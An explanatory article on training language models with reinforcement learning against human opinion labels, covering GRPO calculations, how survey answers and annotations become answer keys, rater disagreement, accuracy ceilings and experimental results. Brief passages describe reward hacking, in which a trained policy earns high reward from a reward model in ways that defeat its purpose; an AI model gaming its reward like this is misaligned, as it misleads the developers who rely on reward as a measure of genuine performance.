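# Human Opinion Labels as Verifiable Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

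## What are verifiable rewards, and what counts as an opinion label?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model answers each question several times, the program marks every answer right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the right answers more likely. Developers first used the method for mathematics and programming, where it helped produce the "reasoning models" that appeared from late 2024 onwards. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to questions such as whether the government should do more for people in need. For these questions, the program checks the model's answer against a stored opinion, which somebody gave in a survey or recorded while judging a text.

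### From prompt to update

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the method with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The training software sends this prompt to the model and samples several answers. (Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.) Each answer contains a reasoning trace, in which the model lists and adds the primes, followed by a final answer in a box. A search pattern extracts the boxed answer, and a program compares it with the answer key, 77. The program returns an exact-match reward, which is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the matching answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. A training run may go over the same few questions hundreds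 or thousands of times, while ordinary fine-tuning on written examples usually takes one or two passes.

The check covers only the final answer, so a trace with two arithmetic errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no errors.

A programming task can have many correct solutions, so the checker runs the model's code on test cases. In Lambert's example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers must return 55 when given 10. Survey data is more like the arithmetic problem, because the program compares the model's answer with one stored answer.

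*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models that Lambert co-wrote, named RLVR. It used the method on 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. The method became famous a few months later through *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, rewarded a model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, and gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

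### How RLVR differs from learning from human feedback

RLVR modifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from its fine-tuned version.

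The reward model turns comparisons into scores by way of a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point lead therefore means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score on its own does not measure quality.

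RLVR keeps the objective, including the penalty, but replaces the reward model with a checking program. This removes one source of error, because a reward model only estimates what people like, and a policy can drift during training towards answers that the estimate overrates. DeepSeek-AI said it used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Tulu 3* reports that adding the reward model's scores to the program's verdict gave worse results on school mathematics than using the verdict alone.

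DeepSeek-AI still used reward models trained on preferences for general requests, which had no answer key. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking.

### The GRPO calculation

The training algorithm determines how far a reward of 1 or 0 moves the model. Most of the experiments on opinion data use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier work used proximal policy optimization, which needs an additional model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

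For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Two restraints apply to the update: a limit on how much a single step can change the probabilities, and the penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

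Suppose a survey respondent answered Yes to a question, and the model, prompted to answer as that respondent, gives eight answers, three Yes and five No. Each Yes receives a reward of 1 and each No receives 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each Yes answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each No answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore makes the arguments before a Yes more likely, along with the Yes itself, whether or not they resemble the respondent's own reasons.

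The size of the push depends on how rare the matching answer was. If only one of the eight answers were Yes, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight or none were Yes, the rewards would be equal, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round.

Implementations calculate advantages slightly differently. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also samples eight answers per question, but computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight, which would change the advantages in the example to +1.21 and −0.72. Dr. GRPO, one of several later variants listed in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does not divide by the standard deviation and would give +0.625 and −0.375. These choices don't change which answers the algorithm favours, because that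 depends only on the answer key.

### Four kinds of opinion label

An opinion label is a recorded human judgment used as data. The most familiar kind is the survey answer, in which a person reports their own view. For example, *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) uses a question on whether the government should provide more assistance to people in need, should provide less, or is providing about the right amount. The question comes from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls.

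An annotation is a judgment about a particular item, usually made under instructions. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good questions about research, had human annotators judge such questions on three criteria. Having people judge all 15,500 questions would have been expensive, and tired annotators might have judged badly, so *IntelliAsk* trained a reward model on the annotations it had.

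In a preference vote, a person compares two or more answers and picks the best. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One model, asked who the president of South Africa was, replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, since political positions can change. The participant preferred the second reply, but the vote doesn't show whether that was because it was correct, fuller or more careful.

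Rubric items are criteria for judging answers that someone, often an expert, writes in advance. A rubric is a weighted list of these items, and a judge marks each one as met or not met. For example, a doctor might write a rubric for replies to a question about chest pain: five points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, three for asking about other symptoms, and two for plain language. A reply that tells the reader to call an ambulance and uses plain language, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores 7 out of 10. The choice of items and weights is the doctor's opinion, and a colleague might well have weighted them differently.

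Much of what machine-learning papers call preference data contains no human judgments, though it may imitate them well or badly. *Tulu 3* used ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o to create its preference pairs, and DeepSeek-AI used comparisons by its own DeepSeek-V3 model to create its pairs for helpfulness.

### One question, three answer keys

A developer who has opinion labels still has to decide what the model should reproduce. This could be one person's answer, the most common answer in a group, or the group's answer distribution (the share of people who chose each option).

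A poll shows how much these can differ. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The table gives the key for each target, with an invented respondent in the first row.

| What the model should reproduce | Answer key |
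|---|---|
| One person's answer | "Equally concerned and excited" |
| The group's most common answer | "More concerned than excited" |
| The group's answer distribution | 52, 37 and 9 percent (the rest did not answer) |

A model that always answered "more concerned than excited" would be entirely correct under the second key, but it would match only about half of the individual respondents and would badly misrepresent American opinion.

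*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for each of 21 American voters, 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates and six German parties, treating each party as if it were a person. The prompt doesn't describe the person beyond a country label, so the model must learn the person's views from the rewards. Ma and colleagues instead train one model for all respondents and put each respondent's age, party, religion and other attributes in the prompt. Two people with the same profile can still give different answers, in which case the model is trained on contradictory answer keys for what is effectively the same prompt.

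Zhang and colleagues name a demographic group, such as liberals, in their OpinionQA prompt and give a reward of 1 if the model's final answer is the one that group chose most often. The correct answer therefore depends on the group. Ma and colleagues examine a question about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, to which 52 percent of Democrats and 13 percent of Republicans answered "a great deal". That is the correct answer for Democrats but almost certainly not for Republicans, since 13 percent could be the largest share only if the question had at least eight options.

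A single sampled answer cannot be graded by exact match against an answer distribution, because the answer is one option and the distribution gives a percentage for each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways for a model to reproduce a distribution. In emulation, the model answers many times as individual members of the population, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. These are different skills, and the reward has to fit the one the developer wants.

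The right target depends on the use. Berdoz and colleagues have in mind "digital twins" that could vote on a citizen's behalf, which would be useless if they voted like the citizen's neighbours. Zhang and colleagues want a model that can adopt a stated perspective on request. Ma and colleagues want to simulate survey respondents for social science, where the minority answers matter as much as the most common one.

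### The appeal and the difficulty

Much of the interest comes from RLVR's success in mathematics. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey of training environments, notes that RLVR still falls short in areas such as writing, medical consultation and policy making, where there is often no ground truth, and lists several attempts to extend it to them. Opinion data also suits RLVR because polls have accumulated many questions with fixed options and a recorded choice, which is the form an exact-match check needs. Polls seldom record why people answered as they did, but RLVR doesn't need reasoning to copy, since the model produces its own. Early results from models trained this way are mixed.

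Researchers disagree over whether this properly counts as RLVR. Liu and colleagues hold that the method applies only where outputs can be objectively verified, and leave subjective tasks to RLHF. Berdoz and colleagues call the recorded choice the "ground-truth survey response" and treat it like the answer to a mathematics problem. Both positions are defensible because they concern different claims. If a respondent ticked Yes, that choice is a fact, and a program can check a model's answer against it without error. But this does not show that Yes is the correct answer, that other careful people would give it, or even that the same respondent would give it again next month.

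Checking an answer against an opinion label is therefore as mechanical as checking arithmetic, but the label records a person's judgment. In Liu and colleagues' account, the uncertainty in RLHF comes mainly from noisy and varied human feedback, and RLVR largely avoids it. Using an opinion label as the answer key brings that uncertainty back, and the algorithm cannot detect it. If the respondent in the worked example had ticked No, the same eight answers would have produced advantages of about +0.77 for each No and −1.29 for each Yes, and training would have pushed the model just as strongly toward No.

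## How does a survey answer or annotation become an answer key?

A survey answer records which option a person chose on a particular day, in response to a particular wording of a question. Before a program can check a model's output against that answer, researchers decide whose answers to use and turn the question into a prompt. They often merge some options or combine many people's answers into one. These decisions remove information, and some change which answer earns the reward.

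### Choosing the people and the wording

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. Each poll supplied around 100 questions and the answers of thousands of people, along with their age, party, religion and other characteristics. The researchers wanted to measure which groups' opinions a model's answers resemble. They stressed that the questions have no correct answers, and they warned developers against optimizing for the dataset indiscriminately. The answer keys that Zhang and colleagues took from OpinionQA therefore record only what each group tends to think.

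Berdoz and colleagues modelled 21 American voters from the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. They took three people from each of seven points on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. This covers the political range, but extreme views are much more common among the 21 than in the electorate.

The order of the questions can matter as much as the choice of people. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe a Cold War experiment that asked Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States. In one half of the sample, 37 percent said yes. Interviewers first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, and 73 percent of that half then said yes to communist reporters. An answer key that stores the answer without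 the preceding question omits context that can change how many people give that answer.

Developers also reword questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had too few OpinionQA questions for training, so they expanded each one into 25 versions with the same meaning and trained only on those. The key for all 25 is the answer people gave to the original. Respondents were never asked the new versions, but this is probably harmless for most questions.

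### Merging the options

ANES questions offer many kinds of options, from degrees of agreement to frequencies. Berdoz and colleagues wanted the same three for every question, so they rewrote 79 items to fit the answers Yes, Neutral and No. They tried two ways of doing this, a "conservative" scheme and an "aggressive" one. (The names refer to caution, not politics.)

One ANES item asks how often women who demand equality are really seeking special favours. The rewritten item is a statement that they are seeking special favours, with no mention of how often. The two schemes convert the original answers as follows.

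| Respondent's answer | Key under the conservative scheme | Key under the aggressive scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | Yes |
| Most of the time | Yes | Yes |
| About half the time | Neutral | Yes |
| Some of the time | No | Yes |
| Never | No | No |

If a respondent answered "some of the time", switching schemes reverses the key. Neither key is clearly right, because a person who thinks this happens sometimes might well reject both the unqualified statement and its denial.

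Other items get the same labels under both schemes. ANES asks whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a better place, a worse place, or makes no difference, and both schemes label these answers Yes, No and Neutral. The conservative scheme also labels "about half the time" Neutral, although that answer is an estimate in the middle of a scale and "makes no difference" is a definite view. Berdoz and colleagues suspect that Neutral also covers uncertainty, reluctance to admit an unpopular view, and strategic refusal to take sides.

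The choice of scheme affects a model's score. Berdoz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on both versions and measured macro-F1, which scores how reliably the model identifies each answer option and averages those scores. Macro-F1 was 40.67 under the conservative scheme and 45.33 under the aggressive one. They attribute most of the gain to the smaller number of Neutral answers, which their models predict badly. Both schemes used the same respondents and original answers, so the higher score does not mean that the model represented these people better.

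The conversion was simpler for the Swiss data. Candidates in the 2023 national elections had answered on a four-point scale, and Berdoz and colleagues merged "yes" with "rather yes", and "no" with "rather no". The merged labels show which side each candidate chose but not how strongly they held that view.

### From many respondents to one group answer

A key for a whole group requires a way of adding up its members' answers. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues calculate the answer distribution as

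D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q),

where F(h, q) is the option that person h chose on question q and w_h is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1, and they correct for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample.

Weighting can change the most common answer. Suppose a poll reaches 60 graduates and 40 non-graduates in a population that is only 40 percent graduates. If 70 percent of the graduates and 30 percent of the non-graduates answer Yes, 54 of the 100 respondents say Yes. Weighting the responses to match the population lowers the Yes share to 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 percent, and the majority answer becomes No.

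Refusals to answer don't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", so Santurkar and colleagues leave them out of the distribution and compare the refusal rates of people and models separately. The percentages then describe only those who answered. If 45 percent of a group say Yes, 35 percent say No and 20 percent refuse, Yes gets 56 percent in the distribution, even though less than half the group chose it.

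Zhang and colleagues use the most common answer in each distribution as the key, which gives them one key for each of about 91,000 combinations of a question and a group. A group that splits 51 to 49 gets the same key as one that splits 95 to 5 in favor of the same option. On a question with five options, the key may be an answer that most of the group did not choose.

Reducing a group's answers to the most common one also hides many differences between groups. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared pairs of groups and kept only the OpinionQA questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed. Of the original 1,498 questions, that left 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. Democrats and Republicans therefore appear to share a most common answer on most questions, even if they choose it in different proportions. On those questions, a model could ignore the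 party named in the prompt and still earn the full reward. The researchers acknowledge that using the most common answer omits disagreement within a group, but defend it as a reproducible way to tell which of two groups a model resembles more.

### Combining annotators

Annotation projects often collect several judgments of the same item and combine them into one label. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, use a collection of 1.25 million news comments, most of which have four raters. They label a comment toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. A comment with a two–two split is therefore labeled toxic, whereas a rule requiring more than half would label it non-toxic.

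The number of raters also affects the results. With labels from all the raters, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one rater per comment, the ratio was only 1.63, presumably because individual raters' errors made the association look weaker.

Majority voting treats all annotators as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates how reliable each one is. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that each annotator has fixed probabilities of mistaking one label for another. The algorithm starts with estimated labels, for example from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to update the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

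Suppose the algorithm has estimated that annotator A is right 90 percent of the time and that B and C are each right 60 percent of the time, and that toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common. A calls a comment toxic, while B and C disagree. If the annotators err independently, the odds that the comment is toxic are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1.

The method therefore puts an 80 percent probability on "toxic", although the majority voted the other way.

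Assuming one true label makes sense for a medical diagnosis, where a doctor can be wrong about a patient's condition, but much less sense for a contested question. If annotator A belongs to a minority that consistently finds certain jokes insulting, the algorithm will count A's disagreement as a high error rate and discount A's votes. This removes the minority view more thoroughly than a simple vote would, because the discount also applies to every other item A has judged.

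### Changing the raters, the scale or the voting rule

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these choices on the same material. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated model responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each response had about three raters on average, and they gave different scores on the five-point scale in 85 percent of cases.

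Some of the differences followed social groups. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings produced more emotionally aware text than models trained on conservatives'. In both comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better, but only by about three to five percentage points. Raters within each group also agreed only modestly with one another, so no group's ratings amounted to a shared standard.

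To test the effect of the rating scale, Ali and colleagues converted the five-point toxicity ratings to three-point and two-point scales. Training on the five-point ratings lowered a toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

The method of handling disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking the majority by 0.158, using one rater's score by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since raters agreed fully on only about 15 percent of responses. But averaging leaves only one label per response and did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of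 data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. They show that how ratings are converted into training data affects a model's behaviour, but they do not measure how large the effect is in RLVR.

### Slips, instability and disagreement

Two recorded answers to the same question can differ because someone clicked the wrong option, because one person wavers, or because two people disagree. Checking can remove mistaken clicks and repeated interviews can reveal wavering, but the data should record real disagreement.

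With several annotators per item, researchers can roughly separate slips from disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, wanted items on which people truly differed, so they required at least two annotators to dissent from the majority. If five annotators agree about an item but each slips 5 percent of the time, at least one will record the wrong label on 23 percent of such items, so a lone dissent may well be a slip. Two dissents probably reflect real disagreement, because two or more annotators will slip on only 2 percent of such items.

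Changes in one person's answers are harder to see because most surveys ask each question only once. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions about every two years. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Converse found that a person's first answer predicted their third as well as their second answer did. This counts against the explanation that people had changed their minds, because if opinions had been drifting, the more recent answer should have been the better guide. Converse concluded that most people either had a stable opinion or had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private enterprise in areas such as housing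 and electrical power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a stable opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse allowed that a small number of people had truly changed their views.

Later researchers objected that the questions might be at fault, because people do have stable attitudes but have trouble matching them to vague options. Zaller and Feldman rejected both explanations. They argued that most people have reasons for favouring either side of an issue, and answer according to whichever reasons come to mind during the interview. This would also explain the experiment with the reporters, since the earlier question brought fairness to mind.

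Zaller and Feldman used interviews that asked the same people in January and June 1980 about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, counting "middle" and "unsure" as answers. Far fewer switched sides, 13 percent on Russia and 10 percent on services. Among those who took a side both times, 76 percent kept the same side on Russia and 80 percent on services. Much of the instability therefore came from people moving into or out of the middle and "unsure" categories, which may be one reason Neutral makes a poor answer key.

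The three accounts have different consequences for training. If Converse was right about a respondent, the key is nearly random and there is nothing to learn from it. If the fault lies in vague questions, the key records a settled opinion imperfectly, and asking again would improve it. If Zaller and Feldman were right, asking again would show how often the person leans each way, which a single stored answer cannot record.

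### The accuracy ceiling

Instability limits how well any model can score. Suppose that a person has a settled answer to a two-option question but gives it only 80 percent of the time. A model that always predicts the settled answer will match 80 percent of the recorded answers on average, and no other strategy can be expected to do better. Two interviews will agree if the person gives the settled answer both times or the other answer both times, which has a probability of

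0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

So a person who repeats an answer only 68 percent of the time may still be 80 percent predictable.

In practice researchers observe the agreement between interviews and have to work backwards. If everyone is equally unstable and the agreement rate is a, the ceiling is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Converse's rate of 13 in 20, or 65 percent, gives a ceiling of 77 percent. But the same rate would arise if 30 percent of people always repeated their answer and 70 percent tossed a coin. The ceiling would then be 65 percent, because a model could match all of the stable people but only half of the rest. Mixtures of the two cases fall in between, so a 65 percent rate is compatible with any ceiling from 65 to 77 percent. The calculation assumes that the interviews are independent and that nobody's opinion has really changed. The estimated ceiling will be too high if people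 remember and repeat their earlier answers, and too low if they have changed their minds.

The ceiling also depends on who is answering. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same position after two years, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent. If Swiss parliamentary candidates are similarly consistent, the best average accuracy Berdoz and colleagues report for them, about 74 percent, is well below that ceiling. The same score for ordinary voters might be close to their ceiling.

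A ceiling is an average, so a model can score above it by luck on a short test. Berdoz and colleagues test each candidate's model on 12 questions. If a candidate gave settled answers 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicted the settled answer would get 11 or 12 questions right in 27 percent of such tests.

If a model knows only a person's profile, its accuracy at predicting that person's answer has a lower ceiling, which is the share of people with that profile who gave the most common answer. This holds however stable their opinions are. The ceiling is much higher for predicting the most common answer itself, because individual mistakes largely cancel out in a big sample.

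### AI as respondent and annotator

All of this assumes that a person gave the answer and meant it. Online surveys that pay anyone a small amount to take part attract some people who click through without reading. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 12 percent of adults under 30 in one such survey claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. OpinionQA uses data from the American Trends Panel, which recruits its members by random sampling, so this problem is smaller for OpinionQA than for data from open online panels.

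Language models can now produce far more plausible false answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, the trick questions used to catch careless participants. Ali and colleagues, like many others, relied on such checks. Passing them is no longer good evidence that a person answered the survey, although Westwood's result does not show that AI wrote the answers in any particular dataset. If AI-written answers enter an answer key, training rewards a model for agreeing with another model.

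Researchers also deliberately replace human annotators with models to save money. Yue and Vance found that this can introduce errors that people rarely make. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more second-person words. The figures for a single human rater were 6 and 10 percent. All seven language models in the study showed this bias to some degree.

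The errors created a trend that was absent from the human labels. Replies deep in a discussion address somebody more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.12 in the human labels. High overall agreement with human labels would not have ruled this out, because Yue and Vance proved that a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) could still report a trend anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65. They recommend correcting the model's estimates with a carefully chosen sample labelled by people. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

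Model labels can also hide disagreement. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict how annotators would split over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On items that had split the annotators, reasoning models trained with RLVR predicted the split more accurately than comparable RLHF models in only 18 percent of comparisons. A developer who used such a model to find questions people disagree on would miss many of them.

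## How well does training on opinion labels work?

Models trained on opinion labels usually match those labels more often than they did before training, even on new questions. Reinforcement learning typically adds a few percentage points to what is achieved by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples such as a question followed by the correct answer. Researchers have rarely checked whether the trained models also beat simple statistical predictors, and the results are mixed.

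### One model for each person or party

The most direct test comes from Berdoz and colleagues, who tested each of their models on questions left out of its training.

| Data | Who the models represent | Training questions | Test questions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 18 candidates, three from each of six parties | 48 | 12 | Yes, No |
| German | 6 parties | 646 to 760 | 30 | Yes, Neutral, No |
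| US | 21 voters | 67 | 12 | Yes, Neutral, No |

The German training questions came from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches voters with parties. The test questions came from a separate questionnaire for the 2024 European elections.

The reward had three parts:

R = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + 1 × correctness.

Each of four tags in the right place added 0.25 to the reward, so a properly laid-out answer earned 1 for format. Correctness was scored by exact match. The length penalty was proportional to the number of tokens by which the reasoning trace missed a target length, and a trace 100 tokens over the target lost as much as a correct answer gained. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the format score stops affecting training once every answer has its tags. The length penalty can keep offsetting the correctness reward as long as the lengths vary.

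Berdoz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on short arguments followed by the person's answer. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the arguments for the Swiss and American questions, and the German data included the parties' own comments on their positions. They also tried fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and a method without training that puts the person's answers to other questions in the prompt. The table gives macro-F1, on which random guessing scores 50 for the Swiss data and 33.3 for the rest.

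| Data | Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 63.4 | 55.1 | **66.9** |
| Swiss | Qwen3 8B | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | **65.1** |
| Swiss | Magistral 24B | 66.2 | 67.6 | 60.6 | **70.7** |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 49.0 | 37.3 | **52.5** |
| German | Qwen3 8B | 26.2 | 42.9 | 31.4 | **49.4** |
| German | Magistral 24B | 26.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 | **53.2** |
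| US | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2 | **42.8** | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| US | Qwen3 8B | 23.2 | 35.1 | 31.5 | **38.4** |
| US | Magistral 24B | 19.2 | 39.2 | 43.8 | **45.4** |

GRPO alone did worse than fine-tuning in eight of the nine rows. Combining the two gave the best score in eight rows and beat fine-tuning by 3.3 points on average. The exception to each result is in the American data.

GRPO probably needs the earlier fine-tuning stage because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. For example, one right-wing American voter agreed that it is not a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. Llama disagreed before training. If it disagrees in all eight sampled answers, the correctness score cannot push it towards agreeing. Fine-tuning on the voter's real answers makes Llama more likely to agree occasionally, and GRPO can then reinforce those answers.

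GRPO looks somewhat better on plain accuracy. GRPO alone trailed fine-tuning in six of the nine rows instead of eight, and the combination came first or tied for first in all nine. The combination's accuracy was 71 to 74 percent on the Swiss data, 71 to 75 percent on the German data and 55 to 62 percent on the American data.

These differences are small for the size of the tests. With 12 test questions, one question changes a model's accuracy by more than eight points. The 18 Swiss models gave 216 test answers in all, so an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way. Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of that error, but all the candidates answered the same 12 questions, so one unusual question could affect every model. The combination also had more training, with 800 steps of each method.

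Berdoz and colleagues found significant differences in four of the nine comparisons between the combination and fine-tuning, after correcting for the number of tests. However, the tests compared eight sets of answers sampled from the same trained models, so they show that these differences are larger than the randomness in sampling, but not that other voters or questions would give the same ranking.

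### Neutral answers and right-wing profiles

The American scores are the lowest, partly because of Neutral answers. Llama's accuracy after both stages of training was 59.2 percent on all the test questions, and 71.4 percent when Berdoz and colleagues excluded those the voter had answered Neutral. Across the 21 voters, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points in the share of Neutral answers. These figures imply that about 22 percent of the test answers were Neutral and that the model probably got fewer than one in five of them right, compared with one in three for random guessing. Neutral covers several kinds of answer, so there may be little consistent pattern to learn.

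The models also predicted left-wing people's answers better than right-wing people's. The gap was clearest among the Swiss candidates, who had no Neutral option. In the American data, right-wing voters chose Neutral most often, but they remained harder to predict even after the researchers removed those answers.

One possible cause is that the underlying language models lean left, as several earlier studies found. To test this, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss answer in both the training and test questions and trained Llama again. This roughly turns a right-wing candidate into a left-wing one and vice versa. If the model's leaning caused the whole gap, the reversed right-wing candidates should have been about as easy to predict as the real left-wing ones. Their scores rose, but not that far, while the scores of the reversed left-wing candidates fell to about where the right-wing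 scores had started. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that left-wing profiles may simply be easier to learn.

Another reading is possible, because reversing every answer also reverses those on which left and right agree. The artificial left-wing candidates therefore hold some positions that hardly any real politician holds. This would make both sides harder to predict after the reversal, and could produce the same pattern even if the model's leaning were the only cause. The experiment is too small to show which reading is right, with six candidates in each group and 12 test questions per candidate.

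The political viewpoint of the arguments used for fine-tuning also affected the scores. When a model wrote all the arguments from a progressive viewpoint, scores for right-wing candidates fell sharply. Conservative arguments lowered the scores of left-wing candidates, but by less. Neither set consistently helped the side it favoured.

Despite the supposed left-wing leaning, models trained on the answers of left-wing and centrist candidates gave more right-wing answers than the candidates themselves, while models trained on those of right-wing candidates gave more left-wing ones. Random errors may explain part of this, since any mistake about a candidate who always takes the left-wing position is a move to the right.

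### One model for many groups

Zhang and colleagues had far more data and an easier target, the most common answer in each group. They trained one model on 77,000 question-group pairs from OpinionQA and tested it on 9,000 pairs with different questions. They repeated the experiment on Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of 31,000 situations paired with moral considerations. For example, stealing food to feed orphans is paired with the right to life and wellbeing. The model has to classify whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. They used 174,000 examples for training and 22,000 for testing.

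Zhang and colleagues used the exact-match reward alone, with no credit for format or length. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on AI-written reasoning and answers | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
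| RLVR | **81.1** | **81.3** | **72.3** | **70.2** |

RLVR beat fine-tuning on answers in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.6 points. Both trained models also beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model that scored 76.5 and 66.3 percent without training on these datasets. The Llama results are more reliable evidence for RLVR because both methods started from the same version of the model. With Qwen, RLVR started from a version that could already follow instructions, while fine-tuning started from the base model. That difference could account for the whole 0.8-point gain on OpinionQA.

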